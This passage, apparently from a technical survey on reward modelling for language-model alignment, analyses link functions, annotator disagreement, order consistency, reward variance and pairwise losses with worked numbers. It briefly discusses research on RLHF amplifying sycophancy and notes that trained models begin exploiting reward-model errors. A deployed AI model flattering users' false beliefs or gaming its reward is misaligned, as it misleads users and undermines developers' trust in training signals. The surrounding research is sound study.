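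- The loss is convex in the weighted sum, as the logistic and probit losses are.
- The expected loss has a proper minimum. This fails, for example, if some set of weights predicts every choice perfectly, because larger weights would then always reduce the loss.
- Among pairs with the same true gap, the average of any other weighted sum of the feature differences is a linear function of that gap. Gaussian features satisfy this, as do other features with an elliptically symmetric distribution.

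The idea of the proof is to start with any candidate weights and replace each pair's candidate gap with the average candidate gap among all pairs that share its true gap. This averaging cannot increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex and the labels depend only on the true gap. By the last condition, the averaged gap is a multiple of the true gap (the constant term vanishes if the order of the two responses is random). Some multiple of the true weights therefore has an expected loss no higher than the candidate's.

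Where the conditions hold, a wrong link matters very little to a developer. In the limit of plentiful data, the order and relative sizes of the reward gaps are correct, and adjusting τ compensates for the multiplier.

The condition on the features is the doubtful one. Suppose each extra correct fact adds 1.05 to a response's true score, a citation adds 2, and every pair in the data differs by either one fact or a citation, never both. With probit annotators, the logistic fit gives a fact a weight of 1.76 and a citation a weight of 3.76. It then ranks a response with a citation above one with two extra facts, although the two facts add 2.1 to the true score and the citation adds only 2. These are the same numbers as in the chain of four responses. Collecting more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, confirm that least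 squares can converge to the wrong proportions when this condition fails, and derive a bound on the error.

Language models aren't designed to have elliptically symmetric features, and the theorem doesn't cover networks whose features change during training. The theorem gives some reason to expect that a mildly wrong link does little harm, but it doesn't guarantee this for a real reward model.

Shared features can also reverse the order of two responses for reasons unrelated to the link. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues for annotators with different preferences and a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features. The fitted reward can score one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first. Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with a broad class of convex losses, including the logistic and the probit, so switching between those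 two links does not rule it out. The model has too few adjustable weights to satisfy all the comparisons, and the best fit may get a unanimous one wrong in order to match others better.

### Learning the reward without knowing the link

Statisticians have long known how to estimate the link along with the weights. *Adapting for the Missing Link* (Weisberg and Welsh, 1994) starts with an ordinary fit such as logistic regression. It then estimates the link by smoothing the outcomes against the fitted scores, refits the weights with the new link, and repeats these two steps. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) extends this approach to language models. As in DPO, the language model itself supplies the scores, but the link can be any increasing curve from 0 to 1.

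The relative sizes of reward gaps can be learned from choices even when the link is unknown. For the three responses at the start of this section, annotators choose A over B exactly as often as B over C. Under any strictly increasing link, whether probit, logistic or another, equal percentages mean equal gaps. Since gaps add up, the gaps from A to B, B to C and A to C must be in the proportions 1 to 1 to 2.

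Kallus's theorem generalises this. Suppose two sets of scores explain the same choices, each with its own link. Then some increasing function m converts the gaps in one set into the gaps in the other. Let u be the gap between the first and second of three responses, and v the gap between the second and third. Gaps add up in both sets, so

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only increasing solutions have the form m(u) = a·u. So one set of scores is a multiple of the other, up to a constant for each prompt, which comparisons cannot determine. The argument needs at least three possible responses per prompt and sufficiently varied gaps between scores. With only two responses, we can only show that m(−u) = −m(u), by reversing the pair.

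Kallus needs to know the reward only up to scale, because he sets a limit on the KL divergence instead of a penalty strength τ. Doubling every score then doesn't change the trained model, since the developer adjusts the strength of the training until the model reaches the limit.

The theorem assumes that one link applies to every pair. If some pairs are harder to judge than others with the same score gap, as Thurstone's general law allows, the true scores may not fit any single curve. Kallus notes that if we assume only that annotators favour the better response in each pair, their choices generally can't determine even the relative sizes of the gaps in a flexible reward model. He also assumes that the language model being trained can represent the best possible solution.

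### Three ways to train without a link

Kallus proposes three training methods, one of which fits the link as a monotone curve. It sorts the pairs by the current model's score gap, fits a step function that never decreases to the share of wins along the sorted list, and then improves the model using that function as the link. Kallus proves that the exact form of this method converges to the right answer, but does not establish how fast, and warns that its loss surface can be rough.

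Another method estimates the link by smoothing, with the chance of winning at a given gap estimated as a weighted average of the labels from pairs with similar gaps. Kallus builds the loss so that small errors in the estimated curve have only a second-order effect on the learned reward. However, the smoothed curve can slope downwards, so a set of scores and its negative give the same loss. He settles the sign after training by checking whether larger gaps go with more wins.

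The remaining method ranks pairs against pairs. Put the two responses of every pair in random order and define the gap as the first score minus the second. Pairs that the first response won should then have larger gaps than pairs it lost. This compares the sizes of gaps, whereas ordinary accuracy only checks their signs. Counting how many of these rankings are correct gives no smooth slope to follow, so Kallus's practical version uses

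loss = log(1 + exp(−(g1 + g2))),

where g1 and g2 are the chosen-minus-rejected gaps in two different pairs. This brings the logistic function back in, and his convergence theorem for exact ranking doesn't directly apply to it.

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) estimates only the sign of the reward difference between two pieces of behaviour, then uses majority votes to decide whether a change to the policy is an improvement. The sign is much easier to recover than the size, and recovering it doesn't require knowing the link. However, the method never learns a reward function that developers could use to score new responses.

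### Experiments with distorted links

Kallus tested the three methods against DPO, which assumes the logistic link. In the first experiment, a small neural network chose among ten actions in random situations, and a simulated annotator with a known reward labelled 1,000 pairs. The annotator followed the link

F(u) = 0.5σ(4(u − s)) + 0.5σ(4(u + s)).

With s = 0, this is a logistic link with a steeper slope than the standard one. As s grows, the curve flattens in the middle, as if annotators added s to the reward of one of the two actions at random before choosing. At the largest distortion, s = 1.5, the better action wins 51% of the time at a reward gap of 0.5, 56% at a gap of 1 and 94% at a gap of 2. Fitting the standard logistic link to each percentage separately would give gaps of 0.04, 0.24 and 2.76.

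Kallus repeated the experiment 1,000 times and compared the true reward that each method achieved at a KL divergence of 0.2. All the methods did well when the link was logistic, but DPO got worse as s grew. Ranking pairs against pairs held up better than DPO under small distortions but also declined. The monotone curve did less well overall, though its performance barely changed with s. Smoothing gave the best results at every level of distortion.

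The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and 5,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, and an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored them. Kallus treated these scores as the true reward, rescaled the gaps between paired scores to a standard deviation of 1, and drew labels from the same family of links, without the factor of 4. The methods again performed similarly under the logistic link, and DPO again fell behind as the distortion grew. This time ranking pairs against pairs was the most stable of the three alternatives.

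Kallus warns that this experiment is small and that readers should take its results only qualitatively. He ran it four times and evaluated each model on 64 prompts from the set that supplied the preference data. At the default settings, each run trained for 100 steps of four pairs, or about 400 labels. The labels came from a reward model, so the experiment does not test whether human annotators follow such a link.

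Each prompt had only two responses, so the data never included three responses to the same prompt whose reward gaps had to add up. The methods could use additivity only to the extent that the network treated similar responses to different prompts alike. The distortion at s = 1.5 in the first experiment was also much larger than the difference between the probit and logistic links, which never exceeds one percentage point once the units match. The experiments support link-free training when the logistic link is badly wrong, but they give no reason to expect a visible benefit if annotators follow the probit link.

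### Annotators who want different things

Sometimes no link fits because no single set of scores produced the choices. Suppose annotators always choose the response they like better, but their tastes differ. Half of them rank three responses in the order A, B, C. Another 40% rank them B, C, A, 5% rank them A, C, B, and 5% rank them C, B, A. Then 55% prefer A to B, and 55% prefer A to C. Under any strictly increasing link, B and C must have equal scores because these percentages are equal, so annotators should split evenly between B and C, but 90% prefer B.

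A developer can still fit the Bradley-Terry model, and the equation for win counts determines the fit. A wins 55% of its comparisons, B 67.5% and C 27.5%, so the model ranks B first. It predicts that 59% of annotators prefer B to A, although only 45% do.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this happens in general when something missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, affects the choices. With a separate score fitted freely for each response, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here is the average share of comparisons a response wins. The ranking therefore depends on which opponents are sampled. If C made up only a tenth of the sampled responses, and A and B split the rest equally, A would come first. Near-copies of a response can also shift the ranking,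 because they give one kind of opponent more weight.

Pooling different annotators is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fit ranks responses by average value if individual tastes vary around each response's average independently and with the same distribution for every response, provided that distribution meets a mild condition. The pooled choices then follow a link, and its shape doesn't affect the ranking.

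That condition fails when a response matters a lot to a few people. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college applications and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value from the extra text, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 units on average, but 80% of users prefer the response without it, so the reward model learns to score that response higher.

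Knowing each annotator's link would not solve this. For example, everyone in one group might value two responses equally, while in another group 80% prefer the second response by 0.5 and 20% prefer the first by 4.58. If everyone follows the logistic link, both groups split evenly between the responses, even though the second group values the first response 0.52 more than the second on average. Halpern and colleagues explain that average values can be identified from such percentages only if the link is linear.

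Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect these disagreements by learning a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, each response has a mean and a spread, and the model is trained using Thurstone's law with unequal spreads and uncorrelated errors. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the model's input did not include which criterion was used. They measured how often each reward model ranked a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot.

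| Reward model, trained on both kinds of label | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Flexible distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Flexible distribution, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of a response's learned score distribution. Replacing the single score with a distribution did not help by itself. The improvement came from marking down responses on which the two kinds of label disagreed, which changing the link alone could not do.

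### Preferences that run in a circle

Even when each annotator has a consistent ranking, the pooled majorities can form a cycle. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an example with such a cycle, although it uses the example to make a different point. The paper studies when a learned reward favours responses that agree with a user's false belief. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting response, the preference percentage can be converted into a reward gap. If annotators follow the link used in training, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average of these gaps is positive.

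The example shows that the rule can fail when the logistic link does not fit. Responses a and b agree with the user's mistake, while c and d correct it. The average gap is 0.32 in favour of agreement, but the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards are 0.07 higher for correction.

This example counts against every model that gives each response a single score, not just those with a logistic link. In the example, annotators prefer c to b 64.4% of the time, b to d 98.0% of the time and d to c 94.4% of the time. These majorities form a cycle, which no link can fit, not even one learned by Kallus's methods. The example therefore doesn't show that a wrong link alone could reverse the result.

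One way to handle cycles is to do without scores. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model so that no other model's responses would be preferred to its own more than half the time on average. This gives the model a target even when the responses have no consistent ranking. For the four responses above, the target is to answer with b about 42% of the time, c 45% and d 13%.

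## Whether a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly

A wrong link function often distorts the size of the gaps between scores but leaves the order of the responses intact. If only the order mattered, developers would not need to worry about the link function. Sun and colleagues argue that only the order matters in the paper that introduced order consistency, and again in a conference version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025).

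Let r be the true reward and s the learned score. The scores are order-consistent if, for any two responses a and b with different true rewards,

(s(a) − s(b)) × (r(a) − r(b)) > 0.

The product is positive exactly when the score gap and the true-reward gap have the same sign, so the score s must be a strictly increasing function of the true reward r. If three responses have true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, then scores of 0, 0.2 and 1 are order-consistent, as are −50, 3 and 4. The two responses may also answer different prompts. In ordinary preference data, both responses answer the same prompt, but Sun and colleagues consider this restriction unnecessary and recommend comparisons across prompts too.

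Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers use a reward model to pick out good responses.
2. Which responses they pick depends only on the order of the scores.
3. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward keeps the true order.
4. So a reward model doesn't have to predict choice probabilities accurately, as long as its scores are order-consistent.

Sun and colleagues compare this to ordinary classification, where people rely on neural networks that predict the right category but are overconfident. The argument depends mainly on the claim that only the order matters for picking responses. It also assumes that developers can learn the true order from annotators who make mistakes.

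### Learning the order from imperfect labels

Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator picks the better of two responses with probability ξ(g), where g is the size of the true reward gap and ξ is an increasing function with values between 0.5 and 1. Annotators therefore make more mistakes when the gap is small. The logistic link satisfies this assumption with ξ = σ and the probit link with ξ = Φ, so the argument covers both. The assumption excludes annotators who usually prefer the worse response, for example because it sounds more confident.

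They then prove a bound that connects agreement with the labels to agreement with the true order. Choose a number ε below 0.15 and a number δ below 1. Suppose the reward model agrees with new labels at least 1 − δε of the time. Suppose also that, on all but a fraction κ of the pairs, annotators are right with probability at least

ε + √(1 − 3ε + ε²).

Then the reward model ranks at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of all pairs correctly.

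These conditions are demanding. The limits on ε and δ require the reward model to agree with more than 85% of the noisy labels. At ε = 0.1, annotators must also label most pairs correctly about 94% of the time. If δ and κ are 0.1 as well, the required agreement is 99%, and the bound guarantees only that the reward model ranks at least 40% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. To guarantee more than half, the agreement has to exceed 98.4%.

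Real preference labels are noisy. The 73% agreement among OpenAI's labellers implies that they picked the better response at most about 84% of the time on average, so a reward model that ranked every pair correctly would agree with at most about 84% of new labels. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, eight strong models agreed with 61% to 64% of the human preference labels in another test set.

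Sun and colleagues' own example also falls short of the threshold. If annotators follow the logistic link with β = 1 and the true rewards of responses to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, they label 67.5% of pairs correctly. With a standard deviation of about 3.2, this rises only to 84.3%.

Suppose annotators choose the better response of a pair with probability p, where p is above one half. A reward model will agree with a new label with probability p if it ranks the pair correctly, and 1 − p if it doesn't. Correcting a mistake therefore always raises the expected agreement, by 2p − 1, and the true order has the highest expected agreement. If p were 84% for every pair, a reward model that agreed with 73% of new labels would rank 84% of the pairs correctly. So a reward model can still learn the order from labels as noisy as OpenAI's, if it is flexible enough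 and has enough of them. It learns slowly from close pairs, where 2p − 1 is near zero, but mistakes on those pairs also lose little reward.

### Picking the best of several responses

For best-of-N sampling, only the order of the rewards matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is always optimal for this use, because it picks the best of the N responses.

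A reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly guarantees a good choice in best-of-N sampling, but high accuracy isn't enough because some mistakes matter much more than others. For example, 500 responses to one prompt form 124,750 pairs. A reward model that orders them perfectly except for placing the worst response at the top gets only 499 pairs wrong. It ranks 99.6% of pairs correctly, yet best-of-500 sampling returns the worst response.

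The sizes of the scores also matter when developers add up scores from several reward models. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes two responses judged on two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One response beats a reference answer 90% of the time on both qualities. The other wins 99% of the time on one quality and 45% on the other. The two responses tie if their Bradley-Terry scores, measured relative to the reference answer, are added, because each total is 4.4. If each score is instead the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, the totals are −0.21 and −0.81, and the balanced response wins. The two kinds of score rank the responses identically on each quality but lead to different choices when added.

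Sun and colleagues evaluated all their reward models by best-of-N sampling, with N = 500. They chose it because it needs no tuning and because reinforcement learning would have required training a separate language model for each of their more than 12,000 experimental set-ups. As a result, their experiments test the order argument only in the use where its main premise holds.

### When rewards are averaged

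Reinforcement learning aims for a high average reward, and averages depend on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order.

Suppose three responses to a prompt have true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. A model that always gives the middle response averages 0.6, which is better than the 0.5 averaged by a model that gives the best and worst responses equally often. Now suppose a reward model scores the responses 0, 0.2 and 1, which keeps them in the same order. Under these scores the first model averages 0.2 and the second still averages 0.5, so a developer who relied on them would choose the worse model.

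If training could produce any behaviour, a reward model would only need to rank responses correctly, because a model that always gives the best response has the highest average score under any reward model with the same ranking. The sizes of the differences between scores matter when that model is ruled out and training has to compromise. Developers deliberately rule it out by adding a KL penalty, and the limits of the network rule it out even without one.

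Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, state exactly how much freedom averaging leaves. Two reward functions rank all possible language models in the same way if and only if

r1(x, y) = a·r2(x, y) + b(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the response and a is positive. The term b(x) is harmless because every model answers every prompt, so it adds the same amount to every model's average. The multiplier a has to be the same for all prompts.

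Training with a KL penalty and a fixed τ requires still more of the reward model, because even multiplying every reward by the same constant changes the trained model. In the example with three responses, suppose the starting model gives each response a third of the time and τ is 0.5. After training on the true rewards, the model gives the best response 63% of the time, the middle one 28% and the worst 9%. Training on rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0 instead changes these to 75%, 15% and 10%. The average reward minus the penalty, calculated with the true rewards, falls only modestly, from 0.68 to 0.66.

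The effect can be much larger at the top of the scale. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats a reference answer 99% of the time with one that does so 99.9% of the time. Their Bradley-Terry scores differ by 2.3, so with τ = 1 training multiplies the odds in favour of the second response by about 10. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, the multiplier is only 1.01, although both rewards rank the second response higher. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, or that people would care much about the difference.

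### Trade-offs between prompts

The penalty also creates trade-offs between prompts. Suppose one prompt has two responses with true rewards of 0 and 1, and another has two with true rewards of 2 and 3. The starting model gives the two responses to each prompt equally often. With τ = 1, training on the true rewards raises the probability of the better response from 50% to 73% on both prompts.

Now suppose the learned scores are 0 and 0.2 on the first prompt, and 2 and 5 on the second. All four responses are still in the right order. Training raises the probability of the better response to only 55% on the first prompt and to 95% on the second, for an average of 75%. This is slightly above 73%, but only because the model has moved further from its starting point. If it had been trained on the true rewards with a smaller τ and had moved just as far on average, it would have produced the better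 response 84% of the time on both prompts.

Whitfill and Slocum use conflicts of this kind to prove a general limit on ordinal labels, which record only which response is better. Suppose two language models differ on two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt is more important. Their labels are identical, so any training method that uses only the labels must give both developers the same model, although one of them would prefer the other model. In the paper's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error and the other slightly improves two other answers, so counting wins favours the second model.

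The theorem assumes noiseless labels. If annotators sometimes choose the worse response, we can infer the relative sizes of the gaps from how often they choose each response, as Kallus's theorem on unknown links shows. But a Bradley-Terry gap measures how consistently annotators choose one response, which need not match how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry gaps for the two pairs are therefore about the same, although the medical error matters more.

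To measure importance directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with another. In one experiment, people also said which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed on only three prompts. A version of DPO that used the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The amounts therefore added useful information, although choices alone were enough in most cases.

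Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a similar conclusion about a model that cannot tell some prompts apart and has to use the same strategy for all of them. The best overall strategy may be one that is good on all of these prompts without being the best on any of them. They compare it to a compromise candidate, who can lose an election based only on rankings. In the worst case, the best achievable average value exceeds what training on noiseless comparisons achieves by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

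Zhao and colleagues think this is a particular problem for reasoning. A model that checks its work and sometimes backtracks may solve more problems, but annotators will prefer a direct solution whenever both are correct. Suppose the direct solution is better by 0.1 on two problems out of three because it is shorter, and worse by 1 on the third because it is wrong. The direct solution wins two comparisons out of three, although the careful one is better by 0.27 on average. Their theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often training on comparisons causes this error.

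The table lists how far a developer can change the scores without changing the result.

| Use of the scores | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N with one reward model | Any strictly increasing transformation, even a different one for each prompt |
| Best-of-N with the sum of several reward models | Constants added for each prompt, and one multiplier shared by all the reward models |
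| Comparing language models by average reward | Constants added for each prompt, and one multiplier shared by all prompts |
| Reinforcement learning with a limit on the KL divergence | Constants added for each prompt, and one multiplier shared by all prompts |
| Reinforcement learning with a fixed τ | Constants added for each prompt |

### Rescaling the rewards before training

Developers often shift and rescale the scores before training, as Christiano and colleagues did. This removes an arbitrary unit, but it doesn't make the order of the scores sufficient, because the relative gaps between them can still differ. No shift and multiplier can turn 0, 0.2 and 1 into 0, 0.6 and 1, though both sets have the same order.

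Developers could also rescale the scores separately for each prompt. In the example with two prompts, this would make the two gaps equal again, as they should be. But it would also equalize gaps that really were unequal, so the medical error would count no more than the slight improvements.

*InfAlign* (2024) proposes a more thorough solution, which is to replace each score with a percentile, the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the percentiles unchanged. If developers train on these percentiles, the scores affect the result only through the order they give the responses to each prompt.

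Percentiles still assign sizes to the rewards. If the starting model gives three responses equally often, their percentiles are equally spaced, whether the true reward of the middle one is 0.6 or 0.2. Always giving the middle response therefore earns the same average percentile as giving each of the other two half the time. A developer who uses percentiles assumes that a rise from the 50th to the 60th percentile is worth as much as a rise from the 90th to the 100th on every prompt. That may be sensible when the sizes of the learned scores are unreliable, but the assumption comes from the developer rather than from the annotators.

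Wang and colleagues transform the scores differently. They train on

u = log σ(r(y) − r(reference)),

where the reference score is a standard that the response should meet. For helpfulness they use the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the same prompt. The transformed reward rises almost in a straight line well below the reference and flattens above it, so training concentrates on improving poor responses. In their experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, the transformed reward led to a better trade-off between KL divergence and win rate than the raw scores did. Both rewards came from the same reward model and ranked the responses to each prompt identically. The improvement therefore shows that the sizes of rewards affect reinforcement learning in practice.

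Wang and colleagues' method needs more than a correct ranking. Their derivation depends on σ(r(y) − r(reference)) being roughly the true probability that an annotator prefers the response to the reference. If the scores had only the correct order, the transformation wouldn't produce that probability.

### What accuracy leaves out

Ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap between two responses' scores. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 55% of the time and B to C 95% of the time. Scoring A, B and C as 2, 1 and 0 gives the same accuracy as scoring them 1.01, 1 and 0, or 100, 1 and 0. The choice frequencies also suggest that the gap between B and C is much larger than the gap between A and B. Under the logistic link, the gap is 2.94 between B and C and 0.20 between A and B.

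Econometricians have studied what one can learn by maximising accuracy alone. The maximum-score estimator, which Charles Manski introduced in 1975, finds the scores that correctly predict the most choices. Kallus explains that it needs no link function and even allows the noise to differ from pair to pair, provided that annotators are more likely than not to choose the better response. It would therefore tolerate the unequal spreads in Thurstone's general law. The drawback, Kallus adds, is that any two sets of scores that order every pair the same way fit the choices equally well.

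If the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the signs of the score gaps can still determine the weights up to a common multiplier, because weights in different proportions give different boundaries between wins and losses. But the error shrinks slowly. Kallus cites a result by Kim and Pollard that it shrinks like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of choices, so halving it takes eight times as much data. Methods that rank pairs against pairs compare each gap with many others and not only with zero, so they can achieve n^(−1/2), where halving the error takes four times as much data. However, they need the same link function for all pairs.

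A flexible reward model loses even the relative sizes of the gaps, because a neural network can raise or lower the scores in one region without reversing any pair. Kallus still considers it useful to train a language model on the signs, since the model's implied reward would at least rank the better response higher in every pair. However, that reward could lead to a different trained model than the true reward would.

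Accuracy also changes in jumps, so gradient training can't optimize it directly. Kallus notes that replacing the jump with the logistic loss gives DPO. The logistic loss can therefore serve as a probability model of annotators' choices or as a smooth substitute for accuracy. A developer who uses it as a substitute for accuracy doesn't have to believe that people's choices follow the logistic link.

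### Whether accuracy predicts a better language model

Razin and colleagues studied whether a more accurate reward model is more useful for reinforcement learning. They focus on reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled from the language model. If the variance is low, the language model receives nearly the same reward whatever it writes, so training has little basis for favoring one response over another. They prove that, as the variance falls, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. A perfectly accurate reward model can have arbitrarily low variance, so training with it can be arbitrarily slow.

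For their main experiment, they treated an existing reward model as the true reward and used it to label pairs of responses. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs written by Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true rewards without changing their order. They normalised all the rewards to the same scale and trained Pythia-2.8B with each of the six.

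| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own responses | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own responses | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
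| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

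The experiment clearly shows that a correct order is not enough for fast training, since the squeezed reward has the same order as the true one. It is weaker evidence about ordinary reward models, because only six reward models enter the correlations and the artificial one affects them heavily. Variance and accuracy on the language model's own responses rank the five trained models identically, so the experiment can't separate their effects among those models. The advantage of a high variance is also partly temporary. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising sooner under the imperfect reward models and could fall, because the language model had begun to exploit their errors.

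A second experiment used four public reward models and several language models. Training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's own score the most in every case, but the true reward didn't rise as much because the reward model was inaccurate. The most accurate reward model was not always the best either, and the best choice differed between language models. A single accuracy figure can't capture this difference, because a reward model's variance depends on which responses the language model tends to write.

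The results in *RewardBench 2* allow a rough comparison between best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Across the eight strong reward models that were well matched to the language model, agreement with human preference labels correlates at 0.78 with best-of-N performance and at 0.34 with performance after PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One would expect this gap if ranking mattered more for best-of-N than for reinforcement learning. But there are only eight models, and their PPO results all lie within 1.2 points of each other. Their scores on *RewardBench 2* itself correlate more weakly with performance, at 0.35 for best-of-N and −0.22 for PPO.

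Whitfill and Slocum compared two models with nearly equal accuracy, one trained with ordinary DPO and the other on the amounts people said they would pay. The DPO model favoured the preferred response in 51.1% of new pairs, and the second model did so in 51.6%. Weighting each pair by the amount people would pay raised these figures to 52.8% and 56.7%. The second model's advantage on the weighted measure is unsurprising, since only it had learned from such amounts. It also had a higher win rate on Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark (5.9% against 3.8%).

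Accuracy can also be a poor predictor of the trained language model's quality for reasons unrelated to the sizes of the gaps. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Their accuracy on labelled pairs correlated only weakly with the quality of the language models trained with these reward models. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, a score that also counted whether the reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.947 with that quality. A reward model that picks the right response for a bad reason, such as the response's length, may rank the next pair incorrectly.

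*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measures how accurately reward models follow individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores correlate with both best-of-N and PPO results significantly better than those of other benchmarks. When an accuracy benchmark predicts such results poorly, the reason may therefore be only that its pairs differ from the responses the reward model will have to judge. A mismatch of this kind is not evidence against order consistency, which requires a reward model to order every pair of responses correctly, including pairs that no benchmark contains.

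## Pairwise classification losses without a probability model

Bradley-Terry training is already a form of logistic regression on score gaps, so replacing its likelihood with another classification loss is a relatively small change. The mildest alternative keeps the score gap and changes only the loss applied to it.

The score gap z is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat the logistic loss as one of many substitutes for ranking accuracy. In their view, the score gap comes from the decision to maximise a reward, which requires one number per response, rather than from the Bradley-Terry model. Kallus's method of ranking pairs against pairs falls outside this family of losses because each term of its loss involves two pairs.

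### Which losses still imply a link

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers y1 to y2, and training can choose any gap z between them. For a loss f, the average loss is

p·f(z) + (1 − p)·f(−z).

With the exponential loss, exp(−z), the average loss is lowest where exp(2z) = p/(1 − p), so the best gap is half the log odds. With the squared loss, (z − c)², the best gap is c(2p − 1). The table gives the best gap for several values of p, with c = 1.

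| Loss | Formula | p = 55% | p = 77% | p = 95% | p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−z)) | 0.20 | 1.21 | 2.94 | no limit |
| Probit | −log Φ(z) | 0.13 | 0.74 | 1.64 | no limit |
| Exponential | exp(−z) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.47 | no limit |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(z))² | 0.20 | 1.21 | 2.94 | no limit |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − z)² | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1 or more |
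| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

Most of these losses still imply a link. The exponential and Savage losses both imply the logistic link, but the exponential loss produces gaps half as large. A developer who switches from the logistic loss to the exponential loss should therefore halve τ. A switch to the probit also calls for a smaller τ. The squared loss implies the linear link, F(z) = 1/2 + z/(2c), which is a valid probability only when z is between −c and c.

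The hinge loss is the exception, because minimising it gives a score gap of 1 whether 55% or 95% of annotators agree. The percentage therefore cannot be recovered from the gap. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2012) makes the same distinction between the hinge loss and the logistic and exponential losses, which yield good probability estimates when minimised.

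### An easy, a close and a mislabelled pair

Losses that imply the same link can still train models very differently because they weight individual pairs differently. The next table compares three pairs partway through training. In the easy pair, the model scores the chosen response 3 points higher than the rejected one. In the close pair, it scores the chosen response 0.2 points higher. In the third, the annotator clicked the wrong button, and the model scores the "chosen" response 3 points lower. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the score gap towards the label, measured as the slope of the loss with its sign reversed. The losses use different units, so values are comparable only within a row.

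| Loss | Easy pair (z = 3) | Close pair (z = 0.2) | Mislabelled pair (z = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Probit | 0.004 | 0.68 | 3.28 |
| Exponential | 0.05 | 0.82 | 20.1 |
| Savage | 0.004 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Squared, c = 1 | −4 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Squared hinge | 0 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Hinge | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The exponential loss is about 25 times as steep at the mislabelled pair as at the close one, so a few careless clicks can dominate training. The ratio is about 2 for the logistic loss, whose slope levels off, and about 5 for the probit. The hinge loss is equally steep at both pairs. The Savage loss is less steep at the mislabelled pair than at the close one, because it flattens out when the model strongly contradicts the label. This flattening makes it non-convex and, as with the random-answer link, means that a correct label hardly changes a model that is badly wrong.

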